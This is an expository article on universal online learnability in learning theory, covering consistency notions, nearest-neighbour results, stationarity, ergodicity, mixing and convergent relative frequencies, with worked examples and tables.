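# Universal online learnability: which data sequences a learner can predict with a vanishing share of mistakes

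## What is the learner asked to do, and what counts as success?

Universal online learnability is a topic in learning theory, the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies when prediction from examples can succeed. In online learning, a learner sees data points one at a time and predicts each point's label before finding out the true one. The goal is to identify the sequences of points on which some prediction method's share of mistakes approaches zero in the long run, whatever function determines the labels.

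No method does well on every sequence with every labelling function, so any theory of online learning has to restrict something. Hanneke (2021), in *Open Problem*, sorts the existing theories by what they restrict. One tradition, dating to Littlestone's work in 1988, allows any sequence of points but takes the labelling function from a known class. Another restricts both the points and the function. Universal online learning restricts only the points and allows any labelling function. For decades, the usual restriction was that the points be independent draws from one fixed distribution (i.i.d.), or something close to that. Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, objected that such assumptions are popular mostly because they are convenient, and set out to find what learning itself requires. Blanchard (2022), in *Universal Online Learning*, settled the two main questions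 this programme had left open.

### The protocol

Time runs in rounds t = 1, 2, 3, and so on without end. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner receives a point Xₜ from some space of possible points, such as the whole numbers or the interval from 0 to 1.
2. The learner predicts a label Ŷₜ, here always 0 or 1.
3. The learner sees the true label Yₜ.

An *online learning rule* formalizes the learner as a sequence of functions, one for each round. Each function takes the earlier points, the earlier labels and the current point, and outputs a prediction. It may also use random bits that are independent of the points, but no other information.

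The points form a *process*, an infinite random sequence X₁, X₂, …, and may depend on one another in any way. A *realisation* is one actual sequence that the process produces. A fixed sequence such as 1, 2, 3, … is a process with only one realisation. The labels come from an unknown *target function* f∗, so that Yₜ = f∗(Xₜ) in every round. The function f∗ only has to be measurable, meaning that probability theory can assign a probability to the set of points with label 1. Any function likely to come up in practice is measurable.

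The function can be arbitrarily irregular, which makes the learner's task harder. Three other conditions make it easier: the function never changes, so a repeated point always has the same label; the labels contain no noise; and the points do not depend on the learner's predictions.

### Counting mistakes

The *0-1 loss* of a prediction is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. The sum of these losses over the first T rounds, written M(T), is the number of mistakes. The *average loss* is M(T)/T, the share of rounds with a mistake. The theory also covers other label spaces and other bounded losses, such as the distance between a predicted number and the true one, but 0-1 loss is enough to explain the ideas here.

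The learner succeeds if its share of mistakes, M(T)/T, tends to 0 as T grows. The literature often calls this making "sublinearly many mistakes", or M(T) = o(T), which by definition means that for every ε > 0 there is a round after which M(T) never exceeds εT. The total number of mistakes may still grow forever. For example, a learner that makes about √T mistakes succeeds, with 100 mistakes after ten thousand rounds (1 per cent) and 1,000 after a million (0.1 per cent). A learner that errs once in every hundred rounds fails, because its share of mistakes stays at 1 per cent.

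The simplest rule worth studying is the *memorising rule*. If the current point has occurred before, the rule predicts the label recorded then. If the point is new, it predicts a default, say 0. Suppose the points are whole numbers and the target function assigns 1 to even numbers and 0 to odd ones. The table shows the rule applied for ten rounds to a sequence that keeps returning to three points, and then to the sequence 1, 2, 3, …, which never repeats a point.

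| Round | Repeating: point | Prediction | Label | Mistakes so far | Non-repeating: point | Prediction | Label | Mistakes so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
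| 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

On the repeating sequence, the count stops at 2, and if no fourth point appears, the average loss after T rounds is 2/T, which goes to zero. On the other sequence, the count rises by one every second round, and the average loss approaches one half.

The rule has to work for every target function, and most of them have no pattern, so it is not enough that a person would spot the pattern in the second sequence and make no further mistakes. On the sequence 1, 2, 3, …, any rule that uses no random bits is wrong in every round if the target function gives each number the label that the rule does not predict. Such a function exists because no number appears twice. Random bits do not solve the problem, because if fair coin flips fix the labels in advance, every rule's expected share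 of mistakes is one half.

The memorising rule can err only when a point occurs for the first time, so M(T) is at most the number of distinct points among the first T. That number can grow without limit as T increases. For example, a sequence might move to a new point in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and repeat the current point in between. It contains infinitely many points, but only 10 occur in the first thousand rounds and 20 in the first million.

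### Strong and weak consistency

When the points are random, so is M(T)/T, and "goes to zero" can mean two things. A rule is *strongly consistent* for a given process and target function if the average loss goes to zero with probability one (mathematicians also write "almost surely"):

P( M(T)/T → 0 ) = 1.

It is *weakly consistent* if the average loss goes to zero in expectation:

E[ M(T) ] / T → 0.

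The strong version is a statement about whole realisations: apart from a set of realisations with total probability zero, the share of mistakes in each one eventually falls below any given level and stays there. The weak version looks at one round at a time, and averages over all the realisations that might have occurred. Strong consistency implies weak consistency, because the average loss always lies between 0 and 1. (Hanneke's 2017 paper defines the weak version through convergence in probability, which for bounded losses comes to the same thing.)

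The converse fails, and Hanneke gives a process that shows why. The process divides time into blocks, each twice as long as the one before: round 1, rounds 2 and 3, rounds 4 to 7, and so on. With probability 1/k, independently of the other blocks, every round in block k has a point never seen before. Otherwise, every round in the block has the same fixed point.

The probabilities 1/k shrink, so late blocks are unlikely to be bad. The expected share of new points falls to about 5 per cent after a million rounds and continues towards zero, so the memorising rule is weakly consistent for every target function. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so by the second Borel–Cantelli lemma infinitely many bad blocks occur with probability one. At the end of each bad block, more than half of all points so far were new on arrival. If coin flips determine the labels, any rule gets about half of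 those new points wrong. Its average loss therefore returns to about a quarter or more infinitely often instead of converging to zero, so no rule is strongly consistent here for every target function.

The weak version may be enough for a learner that will be judged at one late round, fixed in advance. A learner that has to predict along a single realisation to the end needs the strong version, and "learnable" below always refers to that one.

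### The order of the quantifiers

A rule is *universally consistent* under a process if it is consistent there for every measurable target function. A process is *learnable* if some rule is strongly universally consistent under it; the literature writes SUOL for the set of all such processes. Written out, a process is learnable when

there is a rule such that, for every target function f∗, P( M(T)/T → 0 ) = 1.

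The rule must be chosen before the target function. Otherwise the problem would be trivial, since one could pick the rule that always answers f∗(Xₜ). The rule is chosen after the process, however, so it may use full knowledge of the distribution that generates the points.

The definition requires success with probability one for each target function separately, so the probability-zero set of realisations on which the learner fails may differ from one function to the next. If almost every realisation had to be good for all functions at once, even independent uniform draws from the interval between 0 and 1 would be unlearnable. With probability one, such draws never repeat, so for any given realisation one can construct a function that contradicts the rule at every point, as for 1, 2, 3, …. The definition avoids this because the function may not depend on the draw.

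The average loss must go to zero for each function, but no particular rate is required, so the loss may shrink much more slowly for one function than for another.

### Two meanings of "universal"

So far "universal" has meant success for every target function, but related work uses the word differently. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) calls a guarantee universal if it holds in every permitted case, even if its constants change from case to case. In the paper's online game, the points are arbitrary, the labels must fit a known class of functions, and the learner must make only finitely many mistakes on each sequence, though the number may depend on the sequence. *Computable universal online learning* (Kalociński and Steifer, 2025) calls this game "universal online learning", which is easy to confuse with the problem described above.

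Two simple classes on the positive whole numbers show the distinction this second usage is meant to capture. In the first, exactly one number has label 1. A learner that answers 0 until it sees a label of 1, and from then on answers 1 only at that number, makes at most one mistake on any sequence, so the bound is uniform. In the second, every number from some unknown threshold upwards has label 1. Here a learner can answer 1 whenever the current number is at least as large as some earlier number with label 1, and 0 otherwise. It makes a mistake only at a number with label 1 that is smaller than every earlier number with label 1. If its first mistake is at 50, it can make at most 49 more. The total is finite on every sequence, but the first mistake can come at any number, so this rule has no single bound that covers all sequences, and neither does any other rule.

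Making only finitely many mistakes is a much stricter requirement than making a vanishing share of mistakes, and the learner can hope to meet it only because the class of functions is limited. In this report, "universally consistent" means that the share of mistakes vanishes for every target function. Hanneke and Wang (2025) combine the two lines of work in *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes*. They fix both a process and a class of functions, and require a vanishing share of mistakes for every labelling that fits the class. *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2026) uses the same criterion.

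### The optimist's reasoning

If a process is learnable, some rule works for it, but that rule might be useless for other processes, and a learner who does not know the process would not know which rule to pick. Hanneke addresses this problem with an argument he calls the optimist's decision theory. Anyone designing a method to achieve a goal must already assume that the goal is achievable, since otherwise there would be no point in starting. The designer may therefore rely on this assumption, and should prefer a method that needs no others, meaning one that achieves the goal in every situation where some method does.

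Applied to prediction, this gives the notion of an *optimistically universal* rule, a single rule that is strongly universally consistent under every learnable process. The rule now comes before the process as well as before the target function. (Replacing "strongly" by "weakly" throughout gives the weak counterpart.)

If such a rule fails on a process for some target function, the process is not learnable, so every other rule must also fail on it for some function. But another rule may succeed on the function where the first one failed. On 1, 2, 3, … with every label equal to 1, for example, the memorising rule with default 0 is always wrong, while a rule that always answers 1 is always right. Hanneke's claim that if such a rule ever fails, no other could have succeeded and nothing was lost is therefore right for processes but not for single target functions.

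Nothing in the argument shows that an optimistically universal rule exists. It could be that each learnable process needs a rule of its own, and Hanneke proves that something like this does happen when the labels stop after a training phase and the learner must then freeze its predictor. With labels in every round the prospects are better. If the space of points is countable, the memorising rule is itself optimistically universal. A process on such a space is learnable exactly when the number of distinct points grows sublinearly with probability one, and then memory suffices. The same holds for fixed sequences in any space. (For random points in larger spaces, the corresponding condition counts the cells of a partition instead of single points.)

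The memorising rule can fail when points are drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1. No point ever repeats, so the rule always gives its default answer, and it is wrong in every round if the target function labels every point 1. The process is still learnable because, as Blanchard notes, a rule that copies the label of the nearest earlier point is strongly universally consistent under this and every other i.i.d. process on the interval.

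## Why does success on independent data not carry over to arbitrary sequences?

Statisticians solved the i.i.d. case, in a harder form with noisy labels, decades before anyone asked about general processes. The learner receives n labeled points drawn independently from one unknown distribution, then has to label one further independent draw. The *risk* of a rule is the probability that it mislabels this new point, given the examples. A point x has label 1 with some probability η(x), so even a learner that knew η would sometimes err. The *Bayes error* is the lowest risk that such a learner could reach. In this setting, a rule is universally consistent if its risk tends to the Bayes error as n grows, for every distribution of points and labels. When a fixed target function produces the labels, the Bayes error is zero, so the risk must tend to zero.

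### Consistency for every distribution

Charles Stone proved in 1977 that the *k-nearest-neighbour rule*, which predicts the majority label among the k examples closest to the new point, is universally consistent. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, describe this as the first universal consistency result for any rule. In Euclidean space of any finite dimension, the rule's expected risk tends to the Bayes error for every distribution, provided that k grows without limit while k/n goes to zero. With n = 10,000 examples, for instance, k could be √n = 100. A growing k averages out the noise, and a vanishing k/n keeps the neighbours close to the new point, where η should have nearly the same value. Stone proved convergence in expectation, and later authors strengthened it to convergence with probability one.

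A single neighbour is enough when the target function is fixed, but usually not when the labels are noisy. If every point has label 1 with probability 0.9, the best rule always predicts 1 and errs 10 per cent of the time. A rule that copies the nearest neighbour's label errs whenever the two labels disagree, which happens with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 per cent, however many examples there are. A vote among three neighbours errs 12.2 per cent of the time. Devroye and colleagues show that, in general, the expected risk with one neighbour tends to the average of 2η(X)(1 − η(X)), where η(X) is the probability that the point X has label 1. This limit is at most twice the Bayes error, so it is zero when the Bayes error is zero.

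A learner can succeed on independent data even when the target function is very irregular. In an example due to Thomas Cover, a coin toss decides whether each point is drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1 or is a random fraction, and the label is 1 if the point is rational. Copying the nearest neighbour's label works even though rational and irrational numbers lie arbitrarily close together everywhere. A limited number of fractions account for almost all the rational draws, so they soon appear among the examples, and irrational examples fill the gaps between them.

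Stone's proof depends on Euclidean geometry. On a line, a point can be the nearest neighbour of at most two others, one on each side, and every finite dimension has a similar bound. This bound prevents a few atypical examples from determining the predictions at many other points. Infinite-dimensional spaces have no such bound. For example, the origin is at distance 1 from the unit point on each coordinate axis, while those unit points are √2 apart, so the origin is the nearest neighbour of all of them. *Universal consistency and rates of convergence of multiclass prototype algorithms* (2020) notes that the k-nearest-neighbour rule can fail even in commonly used infinite-dimensional spaces.

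Hanneke, Kontorovich and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Bayes consistency in metric spaces*, found a rule, OptiNet, that is strongly consistent, even with noise, in every metric space where any rule is universally consistent. For a given distance γ, OptiNet selects examples that are at least γ apart until no more can be added. It then groups all examples by their nearest selected one and gives each group its majority label. It repeats this for every distance that occurs between two examples and keeps the γ with the lowest bound on the risk. The 2020 paper has a much simpler rule with the same guarantee. Set theorists widely believe that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute the existence of spaces in which no rule succeeds. Hanneke and colleagues call OptiNet optimistically universal because it succeeds in every metric space where any rule can, but they still assume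 i.i.d. data, so the term doesn't extend to other processes.

### The shrinking chance of a new cell

These theorems concern a single prediction after n examples, but they carry over to the online game. In round t the current point is a fresh draw, independent of everything before it, so the chance of a mistake is the risk of the learner's current predictor. The expected share of mistakes over T rounds is therefore the average of the T expected risks, which goes to zero if the expected risk does.

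A partition of the space into countably many cells shows why the risk falls. Suppose the target function gives all points in a cell the same label, and the learner knows the cells but not their labels. It can apply the memorising rule to cells instead of points, so that it can err only on the first visit to a cell. If cell k has probability pₖ, the chance that it is still empty after n draws is (1 − pₖ)ⁿ. The chance that the next draw falls in an unvisited cell is therefore

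p₁(1 − p₁)ⁿ + p₂(1 − p₂)ⁿ + p₃(1 − p₃)ⁿ + …

This sum always goes to zero. For any ε > 0, finitely many cells have total probability at least 1 − ε. The terms for these cells go to zero as n grows, and the remaining terms add up to at most ε.

The table covers cells with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The expected number of cells visited after n draws is the sum of 1 − (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ⁿ over all k ≥ 1.

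| Draws | Expected number of visited cells | Visited cells per draw | Chance that the next draw opens a new cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 | 37% | 13% |
| 100 | 7.0 | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 10.3 | 1.0% | 0.14% |
| 1,000,000 | 20.3 | 0.002% | 0.00014% |

Bogachev points out in *On the variance of the number of occupied boxes* that the number of visited cells grows without bound whenever infinitely many cells have positive probability. In *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes*, Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman (2007) survey how the growth rate depends on the cell probabilities. If pₖ is proportional to 1/k², for example, the expected number is about 43 after 1,000 draws and about 1,380 after a million. The number of visited cells divided by the number of draws, n, still goes to zero with probability one. Devroye and colleagues set this as an exercise and give a bound that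 makes it easy. The probability that the count differs from its mean by more than δn is at most 2e^(−2δ²n). These probabilities have a finite sum over n, so by the first Borel–Cantelli lemma only finitely many such deviations occur.

The learner does not know a partition into cells on which the target function is constant, so it has to choose its own small cells and rely on the function being nearly constant on most of them. The proof of Stone's theorem in *Universal consistency of the k-NN rule in metric spaces and Nagata dimension* (2020) makes this precise with a version of Luzin's theorem: for any ε > 0, η is continuous on some set of probability greater than 1 − ε. Nearby points in that set have similar values of η, and in the long run less than a fraction ε of i.i.d. draws fall outside it. The proof for OptiNet uses the same two ingredients: the function is close to a smooth one except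 on a set of small probability, and for each fixed γ the chance that a new point lies at least γ from every example goes to zero.

### What goes wrong without a distribution

Suppose the data are the fixed sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …, and the target function gives 1/t the label 1 when t is even and gives every other number the label 0. The nearest earlier point to 1/t is always 1/(t − 1), and the gap between them shrinks to about 0.0001 by round 100. But their labels always differ, so the nearest-neighbour rule is wrong in every round after the first.

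The same function is easy to predict when the points are drawn uniformly from the interval, because the numbers 1/t have total probability zero and so every label is 0 with probability one. In the i.i.d. proofs, a set of small probability can be ignored because the points rarely fall in it, but every point of this sequence falls in such a set. From some round on, all the points lie in the single cell next to 0, however small that cell is, and the labels keep alternating inside it, so it does not help that the sequence visits few cells.

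A rule that looked for alternation would do well on this function, but no rule does well on every target function. No point repeats, just as in 1, 2, 3, …, so if fair coin tosses fix the labels in advance, any rule is wrong with probability one half in each round. After 1,000 rounds it has made about 500 mistakes, with a standard deviation of about 16, and by the law of large numbers its share of mistakes tends to one half with probability one. So for almost every outcome of the tosses, the resulting labelling is a legitimate, fixed target function on which the rule's share of mistakes tends to one half.

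Coin tosses can defeat every rule on a sequence of distinct points fixed in advance, because they label only countably many points and every labelling of those is measurable. Uniform draws never repeat a point either, but coin tosses cannot defeat every rule on them. The tosses would have to label every number in the interval before the draws begin, and independent tosses for uncountably many numbers do not produce a measurable function. Around almost every point, a measurable function has the same label on nearly all of a small enough neighbourhood. A lower bound for random processes therefore has to toss coins for the cells of a partition instead of for single points.

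Coin tosses also limit what a learner can do with i.i.d. data, but only temporarily. Devroye and colleagues assign each of K possible points a fixed label by coin toss, then draw points uniformly. After n examples, the expected risk of any rule, averaged over the labellings, is at least ½(1 − 1/K)ⁿ, which is half the chance that the next point is new. With a million possible points and 1,000 examples, this is 0.4995. The bound goes to zero as n grows with K fixed, so it does not contradict Stone's theorem, which guarantees that some rule approaches the lowest possible risk on every fixed distribution, though not by any particular sample size. An arbitrary sequence can keep causing mistakes indefinitely, since it can keep moving to new points before the learner has seen enough of the old ones.

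The i.i.d. definition of success also doesn't apply to arbitrary sequences. It uses risk, the probability of error on a fresh draw from the distribution that produced the examples, and an arbitrary sequence has no such distribution. Hanneke considers the long-run average loss of a fixed predictor. With i.i.d. points, this average equals the risk by the law of large numbers, but in general it may have no limit. Suppose a sequence alternates between two points a and b in blocks of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The share of rounds spent at a keeps moving between about one third and two thirds, and so does the average loss of a fixed predictor that is wrong only at a.

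Yet the memorising rule makes at most two mistakes on this sequence. The lack of a distribution invalidates the i.i.d. proofs but does not make learning impossible. One response is to assume that the sequence has a limiting distribution. Morvai, Kulkarni and Nobel (1999), in *Regression Estimation from an Individual Stable Sequence*, study fixed sequences in which the share of points in every interval converges to a value given by an unknown distribution, and the average label in every interval also converges. They give an estimation method that is consistent on such sequences if the labels are bounded and the learner knows in advance a bound on how much the average label varies across the points. They also prove that no method is consistent on every sequence with these limits. Their theory does not cover the two-point sequence above, because the share of rounds at a has no limit.

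### Three kinds of restriction

A positive theorem therefore has to restrict the functions, as Littlestone's theory does, or the sequences, or both. Stone's theorem and universal online learning restrict only the sequences. Restricting both can work even when neither restriction is enough alone.

For example, a threshold function on the interval between 0 and 1 gives label 1 to all numbers from some unknown threshold upwards, and 0 to the rest. Restricting the functions to thresholds does not make every sequence learnable, because an opponent can always place the next point between the largest number known to have label 0 and the smallest known to have label 1, where both labels are still possible. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … is not learnable for every function either, as the coin tosses showed. But a threshold function labels this sequence with 1s followed only by 0s, so a learner that starts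 with 1 and then repeats the last label it saw makes at most two mistakes.

Independence restricts the sequence much more than the cell argument requires. The argument uses independence only to calculate the chance that a cell remains empty for n rounds, (1 − pₖ)ⁿ, and this chance also goes to zero in many processes with dependent points.

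## What do stationarity, ergodicity and mixing contribute?

Researchers who wanted to go beyond independent data usually assumed that the process was stationary, ergodic or mixing. Every i.i.d. process has all three properties. Stationarity alone makes a process learnable for every noiseless target function. Mixing can give error bounds after a finite number of rounds, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for learnability. Ergodicity matters most in an older problem, where the labels form part of a random series.

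### Three properties of i.i.d. processes

A process is *stationary* if its distribution does not change over time, meaning that for every k, the first k points have the same joint distribution as any k consecutive later points. The points may still depend on one another completely. For example, one toss of a fair coin could determine whether the sequence is *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, … or *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, …. Each point equals *a* with probability one half, but the first point determines all the others.

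A stationary process is *ergodic* if the present and the future are independent on average over all the gaps between them. Adams and Nobel (2010), in *Uniform convergence of Vapnik-Chervonenkis classes under ergodic sampling*, write this as a limit. For all events A and B that concern k consecutive points,

(1/n) · Σᵢ P(A occurs at time 1 and B occurs at time i + 1) → P(A) · P(B),

where i runs from 0 to n − 1. The alternating process is ergodic. The probability of an a now and another a after i rounds is 1/2 for even i and 0 for odd i, which averages to 1/4, the product of the two separate probabilities.

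A process that draws one point uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1 and repeats it forever is stationary but not ergodic. If the first point lies in the left half of the interval, so do all the others, so the average above stays at 1/2 instead of 1/4. Every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones, meaning that one could produce it by choosing an ergodic process at random and then running it. In this example, the ergodic processes are the constant sequences.

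*Mixing* requires approximate independence at every sufficiently long gap, and averaging over gaps is not enough. It comes in several versions. Hanneke and Yang (2015), in *Statistical Learning under Nonstationary Mixing Processes*, use β-mixing, which measures the remaining dependence across a gap of k rounds by

βₖ = ½ · sup Σᵢ Σⱼ |P(Aᵢ ∩ Bⱼ) − P(Aᵢ)P(Bⱼ)|.

The events Aᵢ partition what can happen up to some round ℓ, the events Bⱼ partition what can happen from round ℓ + k onwards, and the supremum is over all such finite partitions and all ℓ. A process is β-mixing if βₖ goes to zero as k grows. One example is a process on two points that starts at either with equal probability, then in each round stays put with probability 0.9 and switches otherwise. Its coefficient is βₖ = 0.8ᵏ/2, which is 0.4 for neighbouring rounds and about 0.006 for rounds 20 apart. For the alternating process, βₖ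 is 1/2 for every k, and for the repeated uniform point it is 1, the highest possible value.

### From stationarity to learnability

In a stationary ergodic process, the share of time spent in any measurable set converges, with probability one, to the probability of that set (Birkhoff's ergodic theorem). If the process is stationary but not ergodic, the share still converges, but the limit can differ between realisations. For example, if a process draws one point uniformly from an interval and repeats it forever, the share of time spent in the left half is 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise.

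A process has *convergent relative frequencies* (CRF) if, for each measurable set, the share of time the process spends in it converges with probability one. All stationary processes have CRF. So do some nonstationary processes, such as a stationary process with a thousand arbitrary points added at the start.

Hanneke proves that a learner can learn any noiseless target function on a process with CRF. The proof shows that such processes satisfy the continuous submeasure condition, which is sufficient even when the labels eventually stop arriving. For each measurable set A, let πₘ(A) be the average, over the first m rounds, of the probability that the current point lies in A. Each πₘ is a probability measure. Under CRF, πₘ(A) converges for every A to the expected long-run share of points that lie in A. By the Vitali–Hahn–Saks theorem, this limit is also a probability measure.

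As in the i.i.d. case, the first k cells of any countable partition then hold almost all of the limiting probability if k is large, so in the long run the process spends little time outside them. By round T it has visited at most k of those cells, and each visit to a new cell outside them takes one round. The number of visited cells divided by T is therefore at most k/T plus the share of rounds spent outside the first k cells, so new cells become rare. The argument does not use independence.

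CRF requires the share of time a sequence spends in a set to converge for every measurable set, not just for simple ones. On the unlearnable sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, the share converges for every interval, to 1 if the interval contains all sufficiently small positive numbers and to 0 otherwise. But the sequence does not have CRF, because the share keeps moving between about one third and two thirds for the set of all 1/t where t comes from alternate blocks in the list 1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–15 and so on.

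CRF is sufficient but not necessary for learning, as the two-point sequence with doubling blocks showed. Hanneke's counterexample is similar but switches between its points, x₁ and x₀, at powers of 3.

| Rounds | Point | Share of x₁ at the end of the block | Most mistakes the memorising rule can have made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | x₁ | 100% | 1 |
| 3–8 | x₀ | 25% | 2 |
| 9–26 | x₁ | 76.9% | 2 |
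| 27–80 | x₀ | 25% | 2 |
| 81–242 | x₁ | 75.2% | 2 |
| 243–728 | x₀ | 25% | 2 |

Each block is three times as long as the one before, so it is longer than all earlier blocks combined. The share of x₁ is exactly one quarter at the end of every x₀ block and approaches three quarters at the ends of successive x₁ blocks, so it has no limit. But the learner again needs only two labels.

### Mixing without learning, and learning without mixing

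Mixing alone does not make a sequence learnable. The sequence Xₜ = t is deterministic, so every event about it has probability 0 or 1, and the probability that two events both occur is always the product of their probabilities. Its points are therefore independent in the formal sense, and βₖ = 0, the lowest possible value, for every k. But the sequence never repeats a point, and no rule learns it for every target function.

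Gradual changes in distribution can be just as harmful as the abrupt changes in this sequence, where each point's distribution does not overlap with the previous one. Suppose the points are independent and Xₜ is uniform on the whole numbers from 1 to t. The distributions of Xₜ and Xₜ₊₁ differ by only 1/(t + 1) in *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The probability that a number v ≤ t has not been drawn before round t is (v − 1)/(t − 1), which averages to one half over v. So from round 2 onwards, each point is new with probability one half. If a fair coin toss sets each number's label, any rule errs in about a quarter of all rounds or more, in expectation.

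A sequence can be learnable without mixing. The repeated uniform point has the largest possible βₖ at every gap, yet the memorising rule learns it from one label. A less trivial example is a point that starts at a random position on a circle and moves by the same irrational fraction of a full turn in each round. This process is stationary and ergodic. It never returns to a point, and its first position determines all the others, so βₖ = 1 again. It is still learnable because it has CRF. So for noiseless functions, mixing adds nothing to what stationarity already provides, and without stationarity it may not help.

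### What mixing buys

CRF guarantees that frequencies converge, but not how fast. Adams and Nobel point out that the convergence in Birkhoff's theorem can be arbitrarily slow. A bound on the speed of learning also requires a restriction on the functions. Hanneke and Moran (2026) explain in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* that some classes force arbitrarily slow learning even with i.i.d. data. The class of all functions on the whole numbers is one example.

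The usual restriction is a finite *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Threshold functions have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single point either label but cannot give 1 to the smaller of two points and 0 to the larger. The same definition applies to a family of sets, with "inside" and "outside" as the labels.

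With i.i.d. data and a countable family of sets of VC dimension V, the probability that some set's observed frequency after m draws differs from its true probability by more than s is at most c₁(m + 1)ⱽe^(−c₂ms²), where the constants c₁ and c₂ do not depend on the distribution. Adams and Nobel prove that the largest difference across the family also goes to zero for every stationary ergodic process, but without any such bound. *Empirical risk minimisation*, which picks the function with the fewest mistakes so far, therefore approaches the lowest risk in the class.

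The restriction to countable families excludes some odd cases. One such family on the circle contains, for each point, the set of all points reachable from it by moving forwards or backwards in the fixed steps. Any two of these sets are either identical or disjoint, so the family has VC dimension 1. Each set is countable and has probability zero. Yet all points in a realisation belong to the same set, so the gap between that set's observed frequency and its probability stays at 1.

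Mixing gives rates because points far apart in time are almost independent. If we take every k-th point of a process, n points in all, a lemma dating back to 1959 shows that their joint distribution is within (n − 1)βₖ, in total variation, of the distribution of n independent points with the same individual distributions. In the two-point process that switches with probability 0.1, taking every fiftieth point from 10,000 rounds gives 200 points and a bound of 0.0014. Any guarantee for 200 independent draws therefore also holds for these points, with a failure probability at most 0.14 percentage points higher. The lemma gives no useful bound for the repeated uniform point, because its 10,000 rounds contain only one draw.

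Bin Yu used mixing in 1994 to prove rates of uniform convergence for stationary processes in which βₖ falls at least as fast as a power of k. *Learning theory estimates with observations from general stationary stochastic processes* (2016) covers several other kinds of mixing in one framework. It assumes a concentration inequality, which bounds the probability that an average is far from its expectation, with an "effective number of observations" replacing the sample size.

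Hanneke and Yang drop stationarity and limit how fast the distribution may drift. They assume that the total drift over T rounds, the sum of the changes from each round to the next, is at most of order T^α for some α < 1, and that βₖ is at most of order k⁻ʳ for some r > 0. The distributions need not converge. In each round the learner looks back over a limited window, takes widely spaced points from it, and chooses the function with the lowest loss on them. A longer window supplies more points but includes older distributions, while wider spacing reduces dependence but leaves fewer points. With the best balance, the total expected loss exceeds that of the best function for each round by at most the order of

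T^((3 + (2 + α)r)/(3 + 3r)).

If the total drift stays bounded (α = 0) and r = 1, the exponent is 5/6. After a million rounds, the learner looks back over the last 100,000 and uses 100 of them, spaced 1,000 apart. The bound on the excess loss per round shrinks like T^(−1/6), so reducing it by a factor of ten takes a million times as many rounds.

The uniform draws from 1 to t satisfy both assumptions, because they are independent and their total drift grows only like the logarithm of T. So if the target is known to be a threshold function, the learner's expected share of mistakes goes to zero, even though half of all points are new. Mixing and slow drift are enough for learning a class of finite VC dimension, but not for learning the class of all functions.

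Mixing can also make a simple method work where stationarity and ergodicity are not enough. The *partitioning estimate* predicts a number by averaging the outcomes that followed earlier points in the same cell as the current one. It is consistent for i.i.d. data and under suitable mixing conditions. Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz (1998), in *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series*, construct a stationary ergodic process on which it fails. For every i, their process divides the interval from 0 to 1 into 2ⁱ equal pieces and visits each exactly once every 2ⁱ rounds, so it can stay out of a small region for as long as possible. They choose the cells so that, as the sample grows, the current point repeatedly lands in a cell with no earlier data. With probability at least one half, the estimate then makes errors of about 0.5 or more infinitely often.

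The same paper warns that mixing conditions are plausible but hard to check. *Strongly-Consistent Nonparametric Forecasting and Regression for Stationary Ergodic Sequences* (2007) adds that the long persistence in models of financial data casts doubt on whether the data are mixing.

### Predicting a stationary series

An older line of work keeps stationarity and ergodicity but does not assume that a fixed function produces the labels. In its simplest form there are no points, only a random series of labels Y₁, Y₂, …, and the learner predicts each from the ones before. Some mistakes may be unavoidable, so the goal is the best loss given the past,

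L* = E[min(P(Y₀ = 1 | past), P(Y₀ = 0 | past))],

where the past is infinitely long. L* is 1/2 for fair coin tosses, 0 for an alternating series, and 0.1 for the series that switches with probability 0.1. Paul Algoet proved that, with probability one, no strategy's long-run share of mistakes falls below L* on a stationary ergodic series.

A strategy that reaches L* on all such series must learn the conditional probabilities. Donald Ornstein showed in 1978 how to estimate the probability of one fixed outcome from longer and longer stretches of the past, with an error that goes to zero for every ergodic binary process. Morvai, Yakowitz and Györfi (1996), in *Nonparametric inference for ergodic, stationary time series*, found a simpler solution. But a forecaster faces a new outcome in each round and sees only what has happened since the start. David Bailey observed that if the forecaster uses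 Ornstein's estimates, their average error over time still goes to zero.

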